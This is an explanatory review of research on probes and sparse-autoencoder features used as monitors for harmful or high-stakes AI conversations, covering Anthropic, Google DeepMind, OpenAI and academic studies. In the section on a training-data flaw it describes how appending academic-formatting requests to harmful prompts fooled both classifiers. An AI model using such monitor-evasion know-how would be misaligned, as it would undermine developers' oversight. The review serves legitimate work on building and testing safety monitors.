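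Translation may not be a very demanding test. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published an experiment on raw-activation probes that detect high-stakes conversations. When the researchers translated the test sets into Indonesian, the average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.905 to 0.896. Moving from synthetic training data to natural conversations reduced performance by 6% to 13%. Base64 is much further from English than Indonesian is, which could explain why Anthropic's raw-activation classifier did worse on it.

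If the shift from synthetic to natural text is the bigger problem, the human-written prompts are the more important test, and the features did worse on them. On the 18-layer model, last-token classifiers beat those with maximum pooling. On Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed features. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why, but they point out that maximum pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so many more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic training data. A small gap on a single test set is weak evidence, but this is the only one of their sets written by people, as real users' prompts are.

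The researchers call raw activations a strong baseline and suggest that developers may prefer them when performance matters more than the particular benefits of features. Tillman and Mossing are somewhat more favourable to SAEs. They recommend SAE probes when a company has the resources to train an SAE but not to run extra computation on each conversation. With enough computation per conversation, they would instead append a question about the concept to the text and probe the model's activations just before it answers. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, finetuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat all of these methods on the moderation tasks.

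### What the SAE needed to learn

In *Circuits Updates* (2024), published a month earlier, some of the same researchers report that even Anthropic's largest SAE for Sonnet, with 34 million features, had few features specific to bioweapons. The most relevant features covered resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. A classifier using such general features can't distinguish bioweapons very finely from other illegal projects.

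The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data. Afterwards, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts responded to discussion of modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to discussion of dispersing viral particles. These features were more specific than the earlier ones, and learning them required no labels.

The 0.96 on translated prompts came from an SAE trained on what Anthropic's researchers call a 90% bio mix. Someone therefore had to decide in advance that bioweapons mattered, which is the kind of guess that an SAE is supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers doubt that a bigger SAE would solve this, because covering every feature in a layer might take more computation than companies use to train the language model. A company that wanted detectors for fraud, cyberattacks and bioweapons would presumably need extra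 data on all three. Harassment and violence may be easier because ordinary text contains plenty of both, which would explain why OpenAI's SAE didn't need special data.

The extra biology data improved the feature classifier on every test set except the human-written one, and so did maximum pooling. Two of the three choices that Bricken and colleagues found most important therefore helped only on synthetic prompts.

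The third choice was consistent chat formatting. Chat models learn from conversations with tags that mark the human's and the assistant's turns. The training data for the SAE and the classifier should include these tags if the language model's training data did, and omit them otherwise. Adding the missing tags to the classifier's data improved the feature classifier. Consistent tags also mattered for classifiers trained on raw activations, but using an SAE adds one more dataset that has to match.

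### The part of the activation that the SAE misses

The residual is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, x − x̂. Bricken and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the residual and gave its predicted probability to the feature classifier as an input. In a last-token test on Sonnet, a classifier using features alone had done worse than one using raw activations, and adding this input closed the gap.

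The residual alone classified prompts about as well as the SAE features or the full activations did. If the SAE had captured what makes a prompt harmful, one would expect little of that information to remain in the residual.

The researchers suggest an explanation called shrinkage, which follows from the SAE's training loss. Suppose an activation is exactly s times the direction d of one feature, where d has length 1. If the SAE assigns the feature a strength f, the loss is

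(s − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With s = 2 and λ = 0.4, the best strength is 1.8, and 0.2d remains in the residual. The sparsity penalty makes it worthwhile to understate every active feature by the same amount, λ/2. The residual therefore contains a faint copy of each active feature, and a linear probe can compensate for the faintness with larger weights.

Bricken and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and other explanations are possible. The SAE may have missed part of the concept altogether. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), from the same month, supports the idea that residuals contain something useful. It splits the SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. Leaving out either part made the language model worse at predicting text, roughly in proportion to the part's size. Another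 possibility is that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones along many directions at once, so that almost any large piece of the activation is enough to tell them apart.

Repeating the experiment with an SAE that has no sparsity penalty would test the shrinkage hypothesis. Tillman and Mossing used such an SAE, a TopK SAE, which keeps the 64 strongest features at each token during training and sets the rest to zero. If a classifier using its residual, the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct, still performed well, shrinkage could not fully explain the result. Until someone settles the question, a high score from an SAE probe is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept, because a classifier using the residual may score just as well.

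### A feature that exposed a flaw in the training data

The experiment's most useful result was showing what the feature classifier relied on, rather than how accurate it was. The researchers looked up the texts that activated the classifier's most heavily weighted features. One feature had a large negative weight, so it pushed the verdict towards "harmless", but it responded to instructions about academic formatting, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

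This happened because, in three of the synthetic sets, the feature was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a large majority of those were harmless. The classifier had correctly learned a pattern in its training set that would not hold for real attackers.

When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets but did not change on the human-written one. The synthetic sets evidently shared the flaw, so the classifier's mistake had raised its scores on them. This is another reason to discount the features' advantage on synthetic data.

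The researchers then used the flaw to attack both classifiers. They added each of three formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts from the training data, which made 900 altered prompts. Both classifiers rated almost all of these harmless. For comparison, the researchers searched the most heavily weighted raw components for a weakness in the same way. This led them to polite closing phrases, which did not fool either classifier very often.

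SAE features were much better than raw components for finding the flaw, but a classifier built on features was no better protected against it than one built on raw components, because both had learned from the same bad data. A developer could get most of the benefit of SAE features by training an SAE probe only to audit the dataset, then using an ordinary linear probe as the monitor.

Flaws like this are common. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, then retrained them repeatedly, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of a raw-activation probe fell from 0.996 in ordinary testing to 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Of the 50 most heavily weighted SAE features, 28% lost at least half their weight in at least one retraining on Llama, and 44% did on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily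 on the cut-off, and on Llama it ranges from 14% to 56%.

Finding these shortcuts did not let Fomin fix the classifier. Deleting all 14 on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features replaced them. SAE features may even make shortcuts easier to learn. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using SAE features, compared with 86% to 89% using raw activations.

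On unseen datasets, Fomin's SAE probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.838, well below the raw probe's 0.912. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) had reported that SAE features performed better overall on safety-related classification, and Fomin obtained similar scores when training and test prompts came from the same dataset. On Gemma, the SAE probe classified 76% of prompts correctly, compared with 68% for the raw probe. But Fomin used only the last token of the user's message, without the pooling that made features competitive in Anthropic's experiment, so his results are better evidence about shortcuts than about how well an SAE probe can perform at its best.

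### A decision tree over features

Bricken and colleagues also tried a decision tree, a classifier that a person can follow from start to finish. At each step, the tree checks whether one input exceeds a threshold, and the result determines the next check. Their simplified example has two levels and uses three features, which respond to dangerous pathogens, to spreading something through the air and to keeping a pathogen viable. The thresholds are all close to zero, so each check effectively tests whether a feature is active at all.

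The tree resembles a GAVEL rule, except that it learns from labelled prompts which concepts to combine, while a person writes the GAVEL rule. A reviewer could check such a tree in a minute and would immediately notice a feature about document formatting.

However, the decision trees had a lower AUROC than logistic regression on the same inputs. Trees over features did better than trees over raw activations, as expected, since a single raw component rarely corresponds to a single concept. The trees in this comparison were also larger than the displayed one. The researchers chose a depth of five levels by testing on held-out synthetic prompts, and a tree of that depth can contain up to 31 splits. Classifying a prompt uses at most five of them, but checking the whole tree is much more work.

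A tree is also hard to tune. A two-level tree sorts prompts into at most four groups and gives every prompt in a group the same score. If the most suspicious group contains 1% of all harmless prompts, no threshold can lower the false positive rate to 0.1% unless the detector flags nothing. A small tree is therefore a poor choice for the final decision on heavy traffic, though it could serve as a readable check on another classifier.

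*Qwen-Scope* (2026) simplifies the approach further by using a small set of SAE features as a rule-based classifier for toxic text in several languages, with no trained classifier on top. It describes the result as strong. The method still needs labelled examples, because it selects features by how often they are active on toxic and on clean text. Fomin's results suggest a risk in this selection method. Six of his 14 shortcut features on Llama were at least one and a half times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so they would have looked like good detectors until the data changed.

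## Google DeepMind's test of SAE probes on harmful intent

Anthropic's experiment left it unclear whether SAE features help a probe on unfamiliar data, since they helped on translated prompts but not on human-written ones. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more direct test in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team trained SAE probes and linear probes to detect harmful intent and tested both on prompts unlike the training data. The linear probes generalised almost perfectly, but the SAE probes did not. The team, which had spent much of the previous year on SAEs, afterwards gave them lower priority.

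The researchers chose a practical task because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers, they should already be useful for something. An SAE would have looked promising even if it had only come close to simpler methods, as long as it worked differently.

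### Why a few features might generalise better

A linear probe on raw activations has several thousand weights, so it can use many faint patterns in its training data at once. Some of these patterns will be quirks of how the data was collected and will not hold in data from elsewhere. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that a good SAE has one feature or a small cluster of features for each. A probe limited to a few features would then have to rely on the most important concepts, with little capacity left to fit quirks of the data.

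The researchers became less sure of this argument after seeing their results. They now distinguish between two kinds of misleading pattern: noise, which holds only among the training examples, and spurious correlations, which also hold for new examples from the same source but not for examples from other sources. Using fewer weights protects a probe against noise, but so does having enough training data. Using fewer weights protects much less against spurious correlations, because a probe can pick up a strong one with a single weight.

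### The experiment

The probes monitored Gemma 2 9B IT, an open Google model trained to follow instructions, using activations from layer 20. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples and used new datasets and new ways of disguising or neutralising a harmful request. Labels depended on the user's intent, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if its disguise got the model to comply.

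Smith and colleagues mostly used each feature's highest activation across all tokens, as Anthropic's researchers had done. In the DeepMind test, this worked only slightly better than using the activations at the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about the whole request at that token, in which case taking the maximum across all tokens would add little.

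The researchers tried two ways of choosing the k features for a probe. One ranks features by the difference between their average strengths on harmful and harmless training prompts and keeps the top k. The other trains a logistic regression with an L1 penalty strong enough to leave about k features, then retrains on those features without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

### Results

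The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. Single features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data, although the best one from a finetuned SAE came close to the linear probe in some cases. Using about five features closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the SAE probes fitted the training set and did nearly perfectly on new prompts from the same sources. They did distinctly worse on the shifted set, while the linear probe's performance hardly changed. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

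They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, x̂, instead of the activation itself. This tests whether the SAE preserves the information that a linear probe uses. The table shows how much lower the AUROC of these probes was than that of probes trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on training set | Loss on familiar test prompts | Loss on shifted set |
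|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 puts the SAE probe's AUROC on the shifted set at about 0.95. This means it ranks about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on original activations.

These losses show that limiting the number of features can't be the whole problem. Since the reconstruction is a weighted sum of feature directions, the probe's score is

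w · x̂ + b = (w · d₀ + b) + f₁(x)(w · d₁) + f₂(x)(w · d₂) + …

This SAE probe can use every feature in the dictionary, and it still did worse under distribution shift. However, each of its weights must equal w · dᵢ for the same vector w, so an SAE probe that could set every weight separately might do better.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. But the small losses on familiar prompts suggest that the reconstructions may still contain what a probe needs for the shifted prompts, in a form the probe didn't learn to use from its training data. If a new probe trained on reconstructions of some of the shifted prompts did well on the rest, that would show that the reconstructions contain the information.

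The linear probe's near-perfect score also limits what the experiment can show. The team had hoped that SAE probes would keep working where linear probes failed, but the linear probe didn't fail, so an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. The result shows that SAE probes can lose on a task that linear probes handle well, but it is weaker evidence about harder shifts. Fomin's left-out datasets were harder, and his last-token SAE probe also did worse than his raw-activation probe on them.

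### Finetuning the SAE on chat data

The team first suspected that its SAEs were the problem. They came from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2. The SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations, but on general training text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations in which the model replied, so they might have lacked features specific to chat.

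Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data alone and also finetuned the existing ones on chat data. Both methods improved the SAE probes by about the same amount. Finetuning closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe, and the researchers recommend it because it is easier.

Further changes to the finetuning made no clear difference. In one, the researchers reset a share of the features to random values, in case every feature already represented some other concept and couldn't adapt. In another, they added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data. It is surprising that this didn't clearly help, because extra biology text had helped Anthropic's SAE, but ordinary chat data may already contain enough harmful requests. The researchers also warn that their setup may be too noisy to reveal small improvements.

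### A feature for question marks

In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could do well by treating every question as harmless. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and standardised the two datasets to remove these differences.

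Removing the flaws from the data helped the linear probe as much as the SAE probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the flaws and generalised less well. The comparison is therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, since part of the linear probe's success came from fixing a problem that SAE features had exposed and that a company using only linear probes might never have noticed.

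Google DeepMind might also have found the problem without an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws with simple methods, such as running a linear probe over general text and looking at the highest-scoring passages. Where a suitable SAE already exists, though, inspecting its features is a quick check. The SAE doesn't have to be for the monitored model, because the flaw is in the data. A developer could use a small open model's SAE to look for flaws before training a probe on a much larger model.

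### Why the SAE probes fell short

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and guess that more than one is true. It matters which ones are true, because better SAEs would fix only some of the problems they describe.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. People disagree about which requests are harmful, and the model may not represent the distinction as a concept. A probe limited to a few features would then fail even with a perfect SAE, but SAE probes should catch up with the linear probe on the shifted set as they gain more features, perhaps hundreds. The reconstruction result is evidence against this being the full explanation, because that probe had access to every feature. The researchers also point out that it would be surprising for linear probes to generalise so well if harmful intent were only a vague idea in the labellers' minds.

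The model's concept of harm might also differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A reader commenting on the study by Smith and colleagues proposed testing whether SAE features predict the model's behavior, such as refusals, instead of how people label the prompt. If SAE probes matched linear probes at predicting refusals but not labels, the features would be tracking the model's own concept. That would be useful for understanding the model, but a company enforcing its own policy needs a detector for harm as the policy defines it.

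Another explanation is that the SAE has features for the right concepts but learned them badly. One known fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a weapons feature might stay inactive on texts about explosives because the SAE has a separate explosives feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. A probe that relied on the weapons feature would miss requests about explosives. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, so that general features still activate on specific cases. If a Matryoshka SAE of the same size closed the gap, faulty features would be the likely cause.

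The SAE may also lack some of the directions the probe needs, forcing the probe to approximate them with other features. That approximation could work on familiar prompts and fail on new ones. If so, larger dictionaries should help. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note that narrower SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and they list the importance of this effect as an open problem. Their collection includes SAEs with between about 16,000 and 1 million features for the same layers, so anyone could repeat the experiment at several sizes. Testing a residual probe like Anthropic's on the shifted set would also be informative.

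Finally, spurious correlations may have their own features, in which case sparsity does not favor the true signal. The question-mark feature is an example. Such features may even hurt a sparse probe more than a linear probe, because one misleading feature out of five can dominate the score, whereas a linear probe spreads its weight over thousands of components. One could test this explanation by inspecting the features a probe selected, deleting those that look accidental and retraining. Smith and colleagues think they had in effect already done this when they cleaned the data, but they could remove only the patterns they had noticed. Fomin's failed attempt to fix a classifier this way suggests that deletion may not help much.

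*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) raises another possibility, that the SAE's encoder may be at fault even when the directions are right. It studies new combinations of known concepts. In one toy example, concepts 1 and 2 appear together in the training data, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. Even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed on the new combination. Sparse coding recovered all three concepts. It searches for a small set of strengths that explains each activation, whereas the encoder computes the strengths in one step.

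The toy dictionary for threats, payments and weather shows how this can happen. For the message with both a threat and a payment, the encoder halved the true strengths. A search would report the correct strengths of 2 and 2, because 2d₁ + 2d₂ reproduces the activation exactly and any other exact solution has a larger total strength. Disguised requests may also be new combinations, with a familiar harmful topic inside an unfamiliar framing. Someone could test this on Gemma by keeping the SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with a search, though searching at every token might be too slow for a monitor.

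*Stop Probing, Start Coding* also gives a reason for caution about linear probes. If a model represents no more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a label that is linear in the concepts is also linear in the activations. With more concepts than dimensions, this may not hold, and linear probes too can fail on new combinations of concepts. The linear probe's 0.999 on Gemma may therefore not carry over to other concepts or shifts.

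### Whether this was a fair test of SAEs

Marks, an interpretability researcher who uses SAEs, objected to the conclusions. He expects that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, sparse probes on its features might not generalise much better than ordinary linear probes. He thinks the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is, so he thinks the result counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

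Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that wrongly learned to rely on gender. They found and removed the gender-related features without needing labelled data that separated gender from the target. This approach could be useful for a monitor when a developer knows about a spurious correlation but can't collect examples that break it. Marks concedes that on his own task, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. One person who replied to him doubted that the situation would come up much in practice, since a developer could put the effort that interpretability takes into collecting better data.

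Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks in the same exchange that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had done slightly worse than linear probes. He thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

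Nanda's argument is more relevant to a company choosing a monitor. If a linear probe is cheaper and generalises better, it matters little to the company whether SAEs or sparse probes are at fault. Marks's objection matters more for deciding what to study next, because SAE features could score perfectly on his proposed test without beating a linear probe on clean data.

### The decision on priorities

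In April 2024, the Google DeepMind team described its main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. They called the results on harmful intent disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify the change. Other researchers had reported similarly disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and most of the successes involved rather artificial tasks. Members of the team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent experiment deserved.

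Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for investigating strange behaviour in a model and for finding flaws in datasets, and they did not say that everyone should stop working on them. They also admitted that it is very hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one. They wanted future research to identify and fix particular faults, such as absorption, and to spend less effort on reconstructing activations slightly better with the same number of active features.

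The team's later statements are consistent with this. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". That December, the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its prediction about sparse probes seemed by and large to have been false. It mentioned classifiers for personal information as a counterexample, though even there the SAE did worse on English-only data. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that linear probes are better at detecting a concept the researcher already has in mind.

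The same month, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Several of its design choices address problems from the earlier study. Each SAE for a base model has a version finetuned on chat data, which this time include the Gemma models' own replies. The SAEs use a form of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. An extra penalty discourages features that are active on a large share of tokens, since such features are often hard to interpret.

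Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research has lower priority and says the team hopes other researchers will find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues write that they are interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour but less excited about inventing new kinds. They also invite others to find practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines. Repeating the harmful-intent experiment on Gemma 3 would be an obvious choice, since the new SAEs have several of the improvements that might have closed the gap. Others have continued to work on new kinds of SAE. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic published early research on SAEs that work with averages over a whole turn of conversation, which is closer than a single token to what a monitor has to judge.

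## Two broad comparisons of SAE probes with other probes

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tested SAE probes on one concept, so their results may depend on the concept they chose. Two studies from early 2025 tested more tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with other probes on 113 tasks and found no consistent advantage for SAE probes. Tillman and Mossing tested a handful of tasks and found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations. The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they pooled tokens differently and compared SAE probes with different raw-activation probes.

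The larger study, which Kantamneni and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML, isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

### 113 tasks on two open models

Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text. Examples include whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, whether a tweet expresses happiness, and whether a passage contains the phrase "living room". A few tasks resemble safety monitoring, such as recognising hate speech, toxic messages and spam. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens.

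Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main tests on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated several of them on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes use only the last token. To build each probe, the researchers rank features by the difference in average strength between positive and negative training examples, keep the top 16 or 128, and fit a logistic regression to those.

Before the main tests, they tried every Gemma Scope SAE available for that layer. Dictionary size hardly mattered. SAEs that allow more features to be active on each token made better probes, and so did using more features per probe. Sparsity, which is supposed to make features meaningful, mostly reduced accuracy here. The researchers therefore used the least sparse SAE at each of three sizes, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

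The SAE probes were compared with five methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest-neighbour classification, a method that combines many decision trees, and a small neural network. Plain logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

### Choosing a method by its validation score

Comparing methods by counting how often each one wins can be very misleading. Suppose a researcher tests one linear probe and ten SAE probes, all equally good. Test scores vary a little by chance, so an SAE probe will have the highest score on about ten tasks in eleven. The count also ignores how big the wins are and whether anyone could have predicted them.

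Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a developer who has to pick a method before seeing the test data. They trained all the raw-activation probes on a task, picked the one with the best AUROC on validation examples, and recorded its AUROC on the test set. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the choice. The benefit of having SAE probes is

gain = test AUROC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − test AUROC of the method chosen without them

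If a raw-activation probe has the best validation score both times, the gain is zero. If an SAE probe has the best validation score but does worse on the test set than the probe it replaces, the gain is negative. Suppose an SAE probe wins on only 30 tasks in 100, by 0.02 each time. If validation scores reliably identify those 30 tasks, adding the SAE probe raises the average score by 0.006 without lowering the score on any task, although it would look poor in a count of wins.

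This test changed the team's conclusions. In an informal account of the project, Kantamneni and Engels say they were at first excited to see SAE probes win on some very noisy datasets, but they had been comparing the best test scores. When they chose by validation score instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better, so the wins were probably luck.

The test may be slightly unfair to SAEs, because adding several SAE probes creates more chances for one of them to look good on the validation set by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by comparing the best SAE probe directly with the best raw-activation probe, and the SAE probe still did worse on average. They also picked the SAE settings using average test scores, which slightly favors SAEs.

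### Four hard conditions

With 1,024 training examples, or all available examples if a task had fewer, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected SAE probes to help little here, because an SAE discards some information and a linear probe already works well with plentiful clean data. They hoped that SAE features would help when the data was too poor to learn good weights for thousands of raw components.

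| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Chosen by validation score | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Chosen by validation score | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Directly against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Directly against logistic regression | Often worse |

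SAE probes had the best validation scores on up to 40 tasks in some settings, so the lack of a gain wasn't because other methods always scored higher. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. In these cases the simulated developer more or less had to use an SAE probe, and on average it didn't help.

The last two conditions use direct comparisons because validation scores are no guide when the validation labels are wrong or the test data comes from a different source. The label errors were random, so they partly cancel out over many examples. Human labellers tend to repeat the same mistake, for instance by marking every sarcastic threat as a real one. The experiment doesn't show how repeated errors like these would affect either kind of probe.

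Goodfire, an interpretability company, has criticised such evaluations for mainly using good labels and little distribution shift, which could make SAEs look less useful than they are. This criticism only partly applies to the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which tested both poor labels and distribution shift. But only eight tasks had a shift, and several of the shifts were simple translations or changes to the spelling of names.

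### A feature that worked only in English

One of the eight tasks shows why SAE probes can fail under distribution shift. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and the shifted test set was in French. The SAE had a feature for living rooms whose AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 on French text. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was strongest on the English version and inactive on the French one.

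Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether misleading features caused the poor performance on shifted data. They took the top eight features for each of three tasks, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance, and dropped the least relevant features. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a passage answers a question, but didn't help on the third task, recognising politicians. These gains are small compared with the living-room feature's loss of about 0.35 in French, so the main problem was that the relevant feature didn't generalise to the new data.

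The ranking was also unreliable. The feature that the language model ranked last for living rooms, which supposedly responds to laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French text than the living-room feature did.

A monitor based on this kind of feature would miss a threat in French even if it never missed one in English. GAVEL's detectors, which used raw activations and only English training data, worked in Spanish and Mandarin. GAVEL tested other models and concepts, but its results suggest the limitation comes from the SAE rather than the model.

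### Pooled features and the attention probe

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE features, which they attributed to maximum pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated part of their own study using each feature's maximum strength over all tokens. The share of tasks on which SAE probes beat a last-token linear probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The researchers then added an attention probe, with a single query and value vector, that used raw activations from all tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%.

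These percentages are based on few tasks. The paper describes a random sample of 60 tasks, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46. The linear probe also had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46, so no method could have beaten it by much on those tasks. The scores are therefore more informative than the win rates. The table below gives some scores and the averages calculated from all 46 tasks.

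| Task | Linear probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum over tokens | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sadness in tweets | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Whether a person is a singer | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

On average, pooling improved SAE probes only slightly, and they still did worse than a linear probe that used just the last token. The effect varied greatly by task, however. Pooling made SAE probes much better at detecting hate speech and emotions, where several words in a text may carry the signal. It made them much worse at identifying whether someone is a singer, probably because the model has combined its information about the person by the last token, and earlier tokens add noise.

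The attention probe got most of the benefit with less of the loss. It can learn to spread its weight over a whole tweet or to concentrate on the last few tokens, whereas maximum pooling treats every token the same way on every task. When Google DeepMind built misuse probes for Gemini, it also found that attention probes were important for monitoring long conversations.

### Finding dataset flaws without an SAE

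Anthropic and Google DeepMind both found SAE features useful for exposing flaws in their training data. Kantamneni and colleagues did too, but then found that simpler methods exposed the same flaws.

One of their tasks was to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. A single feature reached an AUROC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about writing style.

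Subhash and Josh write that they first believed only an SAE could have revealed this. Nanda suggested checking by running the ordinary linear probe over a large collection of general text to see which tokens it scores highest. They ran it on 2.8 million tokens, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly punctuation. The method needs only a trained probe and some unrelated text, so any developer can use it.

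A second case involved CoLA, a collection of sentences that experts have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent errors were errors in the labels, such as CoLA's listing of "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. The linear probe's most confident "errors" included the same sentence and others like it. Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of CoLA's labels, so some of the language models' labels may be wrong.

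SAE features kept one advantage, on the sentences where the majority verdict contradicted the label. The single feature was right about these more often than an SAE probe with 128 features, which was right much more often than the linear probe. A single feature has almost no capacity to learn wrong labels. But all three had about the same accuracy over the full set of sentences, so a developer would gain nothing overall by switching to the single feature, which must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

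The simple check also has limits, because it shows only the strongest pattern a probe has learned and could miss the second or third most important flaw. An SAE probe's output can be broken down into many features, each of which can point to a different flaw. Kantamneni and Engels also found SAEs considerably quicker in practice, because a public website, Neuronpedia, already had descriptions of the features. A team with a few hours to check a dataset might reasonably start with SAE features.

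The benchmark still had some flaws. In three tasks about the topic of news stories, a single feature had an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently because it tracked text length. Tasks like these can't show which kind of probe is better at recognising a topic.

### How Tillman and Mossing built their SAE probes

Tillman and Mossing, working at OpenAI with a version of ChatGPT-4o, could train an SAE on a scale that few outsiders can match. The SAE had about 512,000 features, and they trained it on 136 billion tokens of activations from the underlying base model, then on 7.7 billion tokens from the chat model.

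In training, this SAE kept only the 64 strongest features on each token. That rule is inconvenient for a monitor, because checking whether one feature is in the top 64 requires computing all the others. The researchers therefore replaced it with a fixed threshold, set so that 64 features would be active on an average token, which lets a monitor compute only the features it needs. They took each feature's maximum over all tokens, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes, and trained a logistic regression on those. The exact number of features mattered little. For harassment, ten were competitive when training data was plentiful.

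| Task | Data | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2,610 passages that experts labelled | 149 positive, 373 negative |
| Violence | The same passages | 222 positive, 300 negative |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 10,000 of ChatGPT-4o's own answers | 1,013 positive, 1,017 negative |
| Sentiment of film reviews | About 10,000 reviews | 871 positive, 835 negative |

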